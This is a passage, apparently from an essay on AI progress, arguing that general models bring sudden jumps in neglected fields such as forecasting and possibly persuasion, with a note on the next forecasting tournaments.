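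General models may therefore produce jumps in neglected fields even while the models themselves improve steadily. A field shows little progress until somebody connects a good enough model to the right data and tools, and then it gains several years of progress made elsewhere all at once. This would explain forecasting better than the other two explanations, and it may explain persuasion. It doesn't explain AlphaFold, which DeepMind built for one purpose.

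It also predicts that after the initial jump, machine performance in a field should improve at roughly the pace of the general models. The forecasting bots gained about one point on the professionals between spring and summer 2026, which was too little to distinguish from chance, so the next few tournaments will be a better test.
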